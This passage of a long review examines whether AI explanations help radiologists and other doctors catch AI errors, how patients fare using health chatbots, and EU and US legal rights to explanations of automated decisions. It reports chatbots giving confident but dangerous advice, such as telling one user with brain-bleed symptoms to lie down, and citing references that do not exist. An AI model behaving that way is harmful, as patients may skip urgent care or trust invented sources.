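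One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, with any mistakes left in. One saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. In the last two columns of the table, the first figure is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and the second is for cases where it was faulty.

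| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Reasoning text | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8%, 94.0% | no such cases, 30.4% |

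Only the group with reasoning text did significantly better than the group without AI. It also beat the diagnosis-only group by 7.2 points and the group with the list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning text helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors.

Their figures do not support that conclusion very well. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw only a diagnosis and less than those who saw the list. Compared with seeing only a diagnosis, reading the reasoning seems to have made them somewhat more willing to accept right answers.

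The quality of GPT-4's reasoning hardly affected whether radiologists followed its diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was faulty. Radiologists checking the reasoning should have hesitated more when it was faulty. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis from the image and only skimmed the reasoning.

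The group with reasoning text also received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, and 13 when it gave a list and only the first item was counted. One more right answer can matter a lot when doctors usually follow the advice. For example, if it raised the share of radiologists who solved that case from 20% to 90%, the group's average would rise by 3.5 points, about half of its advantage over the diagnosis-only group.

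Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the group that read reasoning text still scored higher than the groups given other formats. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format, reasoning text had no significant advantage. Its readers scored 94.0%, compared with 95.8% for the list and apparently 89.6% for the diagnosis alone.

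Those percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and the scores are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them. This second comparison therefore can't show whether reasoning text helps radiologists catch errors, because it contained few or no errors. The first comparison had more, between four and seven for each format, but they were different errors on different cases.

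Longer advice may also have made the radiologists spend more time on a case. After the researchers adjusted for the time taken and the length of the advice and answers, the advantage over working without AI fell to 4.6 points, which was still significant. GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any of the four groups.

The poor result for the list casts doubt on the idea that showing doctors alternatives will keep them critical. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors choose from it and stop thinking of other possibilities. Miller's proposed skin tool also starts from a list of diagnoses, but it might not have the same effect because it gives the evidence for and against each one and doesn't rank any of them first.

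### When a language model leaves out the right diagnosis

GPT-4's errors in that study were real but few. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested doctors on harder cases, where a newer model, OpenAI's o1, often failed. They gave 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital the admission records of five real patients with rare blood diseases. Each doctor made one diagnosis alone, another after seeing ten suggestions from o1, and a third after reading the model's reasoning and analysis.

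The list improved the doctors' diagnoses, mainly among those who were not blood specialists. The reasoning added no significant improvement. When the right disease was missing from the list, the doctors' diagnoses rarely improved, and the reasoning did not help.

Yu and colleagues estimated that doctors' odds of failing to improve their answers were about 46 times higher when the AI's list omitted the right disease, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to almost 6,000. They also counted unchanged answers, not just worse ones, as failures to improve. A list that omits a rare disease is unlikely to make a doctor think of it, so much of this effect may be a lack of help rather than harm. The doctors rated the AI's information poorly when it was wrong, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they noticed the error in time.

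Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is usually right. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could ask GPT-4 to explain its answers at any time, but this evidently did not lead them to make full use of those answers.

### What experience and training change

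Experience helps a doctor form her own opinion, which she can compare with the AI's. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case included an estimated cancer risk, supposedly from an AI system, and about half of the estimates were deliberately wrong.

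Residents early in their training chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases. In the cancer cases, a falsely reassuring estimate cut the early group's share of correct choices from 92.0% to 48.0%. The early group's typical confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 on a five-point scale, compared with 1 for the advanced group.

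There were only ten residents in each group. The advanced residents had spent more years in training and had all completed a period in breast imaging, so the study can't show which of the two protected them. The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and a less obvious error might have misled the advanced residents too.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern in a small study of brain scans. Nine readers looked at scans on which an AI system had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers had called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with its false marks. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones.

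Yet wrong advice had a large effect on the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, perhaps because the task was different. An expert can follow a blood vessel through the scan and see that the mark is wrong, while choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS ratings depends more on judgement, and a suggestion can change a close decision.

Professional status is only a rough guide to this kind of expertise. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers were not significantly more accurate than students, possibly because many had qualified recently. Explanations don't clearly make up for inexperience, since Chanda and colleagues found no link between the dermatologists' years of experience and how much the explanations helped them.

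Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which incorrect advice from a language model misled physicians who had training in AI literacy. Such training is therefore not enough to protect doctors from AI errors, but only a comparison with untrained physicians would show whether it helps at all.

Doctors' skills may also fade if they rely on AI every day. Sánchez reports a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in patients or workload might explain the drop. If AI use caused it, hospitals that rely on experienced doctors to catch AI errors may find them gradually less able to do so.

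### Why the studies disagree

Some studies measure only overall accuracy, which can rise just because explanations make doctors trust the AI more. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case, because the researchers showed participants only correct advice. They acknowledge that the study can't show what would have happened if the advice had been wrong.

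The type of explanation probably matters too. Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations that show similar past cases or name medical concepts sometimes improved doctors' decisions as well as their opinion of the system. Heat maps and other feature attributions more often improved only their opinion. Many of the studies were small or had weak designs, so the pattern is worth testing but is not yet reliable enough to base a hospital system on.

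This fits the idea that an explanation helps when it makes the answer easier to check. A dermatologist can check a named feature against the skin in the picture. Even a heat map can offer a check in some tasks. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* found that four AI systems for diagnosing growths in the bowel were more accurate when the heat map covered more of the growth. A doctor could therefore be more careful when the colours fall mostly on healthy tissue, though the study didn't test whether doing this leads to better decisions.

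Such checks work best when the AI reports a finding. If it misses a cancer, it has no finding to explain, and the doctor would need another reason to look harder at the area it missed. This gap could be serious, since Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

Doctors may also need to watch for planted errors and real ones in different ways. Jabbour's biased models made the same mistake for the same reason, which a clinician might learn to recognise. The false marks on brain scans came from real features of the blood vessels that look like aneurysms. The Spanish consultations suggest that a language model's wrong diagnosis may be one that many doctors would have made themselves, in which case they are unlikely to catch it from their own knowledge or from the model's reasoning.

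### A trial in real practice

All of these experiments on explanations took place outside routine care, and the doctors knew that researchers were watching and that no patient would suffer from a mistake. MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, shows that researchers can test AI on a large scale in real practice. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening in which radiologists had AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Slightly fewer women in the AI group had a cancer appear between screening rounds, though the difference could be due to chance.

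MASAI did not test explanations. A trial that did would use the same AI system throughout and give every group of doctors the same diagnoses or risk scores, which would avoid the main weakness of the radiology experiment. One group would see only this output, a second would also see an explanation, and a third would instead see a plain statement of how certain the system was. The third group matters because a certainty figure might help doctors as much as an explanation, as the small mammogram study suggests.

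Researchers testing whether explanations help doctors catch AI errors would need to know the right answer for every patient, from biopsies and later follow-up, and to count separately how often doctors rejected right outputs and accepted wrong ones. They would also need many patients. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases and doctors follow half of its wrong outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 50% to 40%, the researchers would need about 390 wrong outputs in each group, which would take about 7,800 patients per group. They would need more in practice, because decisions by the same doctor tend to resemble each other.

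A national screening programme could supply those numbers for false alarms, but missed cancers are much rarer. Even in MASAI, each group had only about 80 to 95 cancers between screening rounds, judging from the rates. Researchers would probably have to combine several trials of that size to find out whether explanations help radiologists catch cancers that the AI has missed. Each trial would also have to run for months, because doctors who read every explanation in the first week may have stopped by the tenth.

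## What happens when patients rely on AI for medical advice

Patients know less medicine than doctors, so they are less able to check an AI system's advice, and many ask a chatbot at home with nobody there to correct it. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,660 American adults from late 2025, in which one in four had used AI for health information or advice. The health research organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had done so in the past year. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 62%, but that poll also counted voice assistants such as Siri.

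### What people do with the answers

Most people use AI alongside a doctor. Among Gallup's respondents who had asked AI about their health in the past 30 days, 59% said they liked to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% said they did so afterwards. But 14% said AI's advice had led them to skip seeing a doctor or other provider. West Health estimates that this represents about 14 million people, but 14% of its estimated 66 million users would be about 9 million. The survey can't show how many of the skipped visits were necessary.

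KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health, the figure was 42%.

The share of users who say they trust AI's health information depends on how pollsters ask. In Gallup's survey, a third of recent users trusted it, a third distrusted it and a third did neither. In KFF's survey, 69% of people who had used AI for their physical health trusted it at least "a fair amount" to give reliable health information.

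Surveys disagree even more about how many users check AI's advice. Nine in ten users in the Merck Manuals poll said they checked what AI told them. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online and found that, of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, only 12 had cross-checked it and 30 had followed it. Both figures are very uncertain because the group is so small. Even if the 63 had been a random sample, the true share who followed the advice could be anywhere from about 36% to 60%. Both checking and following were less common for chatbots than for search engines and health websites, so the survey does not suggest that people are especially credulous about chatbots.

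### A chatbot alone and a chatbot with a user

The best evidence on whether chatbots help comes from an Oxford-led experiment published in *Nature Medicine*. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

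Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it named at least one condition on the list.

Three of the groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no user involved.

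| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

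People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. If 33 in 100 chatbot users named one, about 46 in 100 people without a chatbot would have. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Across all groups, only about 43% of these choices were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

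Choosing the right course of action matters more to a patient than identifying the condition, because someone who goes to hospital in time can leave the diagnosis to the doctors there. The chatbots did no detectable harm to that choice, but they didn't improve it either.

The scores for the models alone somewhat overstate how well they would do with real patients. Doctors wrote the scenarios so that the right course of action would be clear to a professional, and few patients would describe their symptoms so completely. The participants also weren't ill. Someone in pain might describe it better than a participant working from a written scenario, or might panic and describe it worse.

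### Where the conversations went wrong

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Others asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which made the model less likely to suggest anything else.

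The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong suggestions when the user supplied more details. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In one case, two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain, which can kill within hours. AI correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither user could have known that a slightly different message might produce the opposite advice.

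Even when a model suggested the right condition, users often failed to pick it out. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". But some people used the models well. One seems to have withheld a symptom to test whether the model's suggestion fitted it, and others steered the conversation away from a mistake.

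### Whether newer models solve the problem

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and companies have released much more capable models since. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

Their own results give reason for doubt. They tested the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored under 20% on the matching scenario. Simulations in which a language model played the patient did not predict the results well either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did.

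Tests of newer products often leave out the user as well. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, for example, evaluated OpenAI's product for health questions on 60 written cases. Such a test can show whether the product recognises an emergency from a full description, but not whether a frightened person would give it that much detail.

Two large Google studies involved real users, though neither repeated the Oxford design and both used models from 2025. The first, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit health app users to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, mostly by asking questions such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse.

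The researchers compared the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses with the diagnosis participants said they had received from a doctor or other provider. The four versions that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate on average and included the reported diagnosis in roughly 72% to 78% of cases. A fixed set of questions from medical training worked about as well as questions the model generated.

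This is good evidence that chatbots can overcome part of the problem by asking better questions, so patients don't need to know in advance which symptoms matter. But only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and nobody checked the diagnoses against medical records. Some participants may also have known what they had before they described their symptoms.

Breda and colleagues also found that clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the AI, though they couldn't ask their own questions. The study did not measure which diagnosis users believed after reading the list, or whether they chose the right course of action. It therefore does not show whether newer models would fix the second failure in the Oxford study, where people saw the right suggestion but did not adopt it.

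### Wrong answers that look right

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier set of experiments, is less clear than often assumed about whether the public can tell good AI medical advice from bad. GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered 150 questions that patients had asked on a telemedicine site, and four doctors rated its answers for accuracy. The researchers then selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 answers that doctors had written on the site.

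In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In another, 96 people judged the answers without knowing the source.

| Type of answer | Readers who called it valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Would follow the advice, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-accuracy AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
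| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers accepted most of the low-accuracy answers, which is worrying if those answers were really wrong. But the paper doesn't establish that readers saw no difference between low- and high-accuracy answers. They rated the high-accuracy answers slightly better on every measure, and the paper's main tests compare AI answers with doctors' answers, not high-accuracy AI answers with low-accuracy ones.

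The labels are also doubtful. An answer could count as low-accuracy even if one doctor approved it and the other three were unsure, so some of these answers may have been harmless. The doctors who assigned the labels knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other doctors rated AI and human answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

The participants also did not have the medical problems they were reading about. They rated how likely they would be to follow the advice, which may differ from what they would do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, notes the same weakness in much of the research on whether people act on a chatbot's advice.

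A reader without medical training has little way to recognize a wrong answer when it is fluent and comes with references. In an audit published in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 250 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to five chatbots. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026), experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

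That result is not an error rate for ordinary health questions, because the researchers designed their prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, as Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains. They ran the test in February 2025, on versions that Particle.news' *BMJ Open Audit Finds Consumer AI Chatbots Frequently Give Problematic Health Advice* describes as free.

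BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning about "authoritative-sounding but potentially flawed responses" from chatbots. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, and none reliably produced a fully accurate list of references, according to TagTeam's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*. A patient given a neat list of journal articles would have had to look them up to find the errors.

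Newer models seem to give fewer bad answers on some topics. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots with questions about a wrist injury. Experts found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers, all from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but no harmful advice. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors, but 11 answers each are too few to tell much about how they would do on other questions.

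AI chatbots still cite references that do not exist. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references on rosacea, a common skin condition, did not exist, compared with 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which may look less impressive but is less likely to mislead.

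### What patients gain

It is often fair to compare a chatbot's advice with no advice at all, because some users can't easily see a doctor. In Gallup's survey, 42% of recent users had wanted help outside normal office hours, 16% couldn't get to see a doctor or other provider, and 14% couldn't afford a visit. In KFF's survey, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason for asking AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. A chatbot that often gives incomplete advice may still be useful to people in these situations, especially if it tells them when they need urgent care.

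Some people get the right answer from AI and act on it. Bean and colleagues cite a newspaper report of a child whose chronic pain 17 doctors had failed to explain before ChatGPT suggested the cause. Such stories show that this can happen but not how often, because people seldom tell newspapers about a chatbot's wrong guess. Gallup surveyed recent users about their experiences, but nobody checked whether their answers were right. In that survey, 22% said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 11% said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

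Preparation for appointments is the benefit with the most support. Among Gallup's recent users, 46% said AI had made them more confident about talking to a doctor or asking questions. The second Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot built for this purpose. The study randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to this chatbot or to an ordinary one based on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The purpose-built chatbot asked about the patient's situation, explained what might happen at the visit and suggested questions for the doctor.

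The analysis covered 802 adults. In a survey afterwards, 73.8% of respondents who had used the special version felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who had used the ordinary one. They were also more likely to feel confident about what to ask (81.4% compared with 67.1%). Clinicians reviewed 272 completed conversations and rated more than 90% of those from each version as safe throughout.

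Both groups used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether either version is better than writing three questions on a piece of paper. It also provides little evidence about the visits themselves. Only 59 people reported seeing a clinician within two weeks, and about 70% of them in each group had used the topics they had prepared.

Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the conversations. In KFF's survey, 92% of people who had asked AI about their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. Tan's result suggests that their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the answers were good.

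Using AI to prepare for an appointment is also relatively safe, because the doctor can correct a mistaken idea that the patient brings to the visit. The doctor doesn't get that chance if the mistaken idea persuades the patient to stay at home.

### What patients needed to know

These experiments measured mistakes and did not track whether patients were harmed. In the Oxford study, averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in about 95% of answers when a model had the whole scenario, but in about 69% of conversations with users. Fewer than 35% of users named a relevant condition at the end.

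The first drop, of about 26, happened largely because users did not know which symptoms to tell the models about, and the models did not ask enough questions to find out. Some of the drop may have happened because the researchers asked the models directly for a list of conditions, while many users did not. The Fitbit study suggests that developers can fix much of this without teaching patients anything.

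The second drop was larger. At least 34 of every 100 users had a relevant condition on the screen but left it out of their answer. They lacked the medical knowledge to judge which suggestion fitted the symptoms, and telling the model more would not have given them that knowledge.

Knowing how reliable the chatbots were would have helped users only if the figure came from tests with people. A user who heard that her chatbot identified a relevant condition 95% of the time in tests without users would have trusted it too much. If she had heard that only about a third of the conditions it suggested to people like her were right, she might have gone to the National Health Service's website instead, though she still would not have known which of the chatbot's suggestions were right.

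Knowing how the models work would probably have helped least, because a user could understand exactly how a model generates text and still not know whether her headache was dangerous. But someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers has no reason to expect that two similar messages about a headache could get opposite advice. A user who knew this could happen might have asked again in different words and treated even one mention of emergency care as a reason to seek it.

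A reason the patient could check against her own symptoms might have helped more. If a chatbot explains that a headache that peaks within a minute can mean bleeding around the brain, she knows what to look for and report. She can use that information even if it played no part in how the model reached its answer. Bean and colleagues did not compare answers with and without such reasons, so their study can't show how many of the lost answers the reasons would have saved.

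## Whether people can use the reasons the law entitles them to

A person whose bank turns her down for a loan can't ignore the refusal the way a patient can ignore a chatbot's advice he doubts. Unless she knows the reasons, she can't correct a mistake or challenge the refusal effectively. European Union (EU) and US law entitle her to some of those reasons. Whether they help depends on how much the bank must disclose and whether she can change anything that counted against her.

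### A phone contract for €10 a month

Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person seriously affected by a decision that a computer made alone can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that this did not amount to a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The GDPR mentions such an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding.

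The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, referred to as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The firm later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

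A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need to know. The expert said this included her data, the formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The firm would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether its account was true.

The CJEU held that a firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm must meet this duty even if its system is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to give CK a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also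 had to explain how it reached the assessment behind the refusal, if that differed from the score it sent her.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be faithful, but CK has no good way to tell whether it is. She has a right to see her data and check that they are correct. The judges did not require the firm to disclose the list of other people's scores, which might have let her test the firm's account of its rule.

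Enforcing the right also took longer than most people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce the decision. The council said the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing more since the ruling. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

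The CJEU had already ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, on whether a score itself counts as an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that it does if the company using the score "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a scoring firm can't avoid the rule by arguing that it only supplies a number and the phone company makes the decision. But the rule may not cover a person if an official has genuinely weighed the score against other evidence.

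### What the AI Act adds

Two articles of the EU's AI Act of 2024 deal with explanations. Article 13 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make them clear enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions covering accuracy and known risks. This requirement directly helps organisations such as banks and hospitals, but helps borrowers and patients only indirectly.

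Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that an official makes on the basis of a system's output, so it could fill the gap in the GDPR. It applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or healthcare. The Act mostly treats diagnostic AI as a medical device, under a different annex, so a patient generally can't use Article 86 to ask why a system suggested her diagnosis.

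In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it did so because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made compliance more of a burden than expected. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices.

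The status of Article 86 is less clear. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part. Another provision exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start from the Act, unless their design changes significantly after that date.

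Every system in use today was on the market before that date. Read literally, the Act therefore gives people no enforceable right to an explanation before December 2027, and a bank that keeps an old system unchanged might never owe them one. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. A court could read the provisions more generously, but for now the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

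### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to respond to a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

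The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender to give its real reasons, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without saying that she had not lived at her address long enough.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a circular that lenders could not use complex models if doing so left them unable to give accurate and specific reasons for their decisions. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the true one.

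The two circulars may no longer reflect the Bureau's policy, since the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and said it was reducing enforcement. But the circulars only interpreted existing law. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which make no exception for complex models, and applicants can sue under the Act.

### A true reason that does not help

Even with a simple score, a lender can honestly choose the principal reasons in more than one way. The commentary on Regulation B allows it to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. The table gives invented scores for a lender with a pass mark of 60.

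| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 12 | 18 | 21 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| Recent applications for credit | 14 | 15 | 24 |
| Time at address | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 42 | 60 | 71 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she is furthest behind on credit history (10 points) and income (6). If the lender compares her with all applicants instead, her largest gaps are in recent applications (10) and income (9). A lender that gives two reasons based on this second comparison would leave out her short credit history, even though it was her biggest difference from those who just passed.

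Suppose the letter lists recent applications and income. She can't raise her income, so she stops applying for credit for a year. If the maximum score for recent applications is 25, she gains 11 points, reaches 53 and is refused again. The reason was true, but she had no way to know that acting on it wouldn't raise her score enough.

A counterfactual explanation of the kind the CJEU suggested would be more useful here, because it would have to describe a change big enough to reach 60. But that change could be one she can't make, such as adding ten more years of credit history. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that such explanations also assume that a person can change one thing without affecting the others. If she takes a better-paid job in another city, her income score rises and her score for time at her address falls. The lender may also have changed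 its model by the time she applies again.

Reasons are easier to act on when the data behind them are wrong. If a lender refuses an American applicant because of her credit report, it must tell her which agency supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, about one in five participants disputed an error that an agency then corrected on at least one of their credit reports. Most of these corrections made little difference to the terms a lender would offer, but about 5% of participants had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan.

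### Reasons for doctors and notices for patients

In medicine, US law deals more with what the doctor can see. Since 2016, some software that advises health professionals has been exempt from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however well it explains its results. Nor can software that gives recommendations to patients, though other exemptions may cover some of it.

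The FDA's guidance asks developers to describe, in plain language, the data their software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they tested it. Earlier guidance favoured software that offered several options. In its January 2026 revision, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

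The test depends on what the developer intends and supplies. Developers don't have to show that doctors review the basis for a recommendation, or that reviewing it helps them catch more errors. It is also unclear how well the test suits a language model, since the justification it writes may not be the real basis for its recommendation.

Patients often have no right to know that AI was involved in their care. No general federal rule in the United States requires doctors to tell them. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care. In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

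Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The rule covers a patient chatting with a hospital's chatbot, but not one whose radiologist used AI to read her scan. An organisation will also have to tell people when it uses a system listed in Annex III to help make decisions about them, but the EU has postponed that duty to December 2027.

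A patient who learns from a notice that AI was involved can at least ask whether a doctor checked the result, but the notice alone doesn't show how often the system is wrong.

### What people ask and what they do

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025) found in *Information that matters* that people want to know much more than which factors counted, though most of these laws assume that those factors are what people want to know. The researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly job-seekers, job counsellors and retired people. Each had half an hour to ask about one of two systems and then voted on whether to introduce it. One system, designed for Austria's public employment agency but never put into use, predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work. The other was a wristband that detects when an older person falls.

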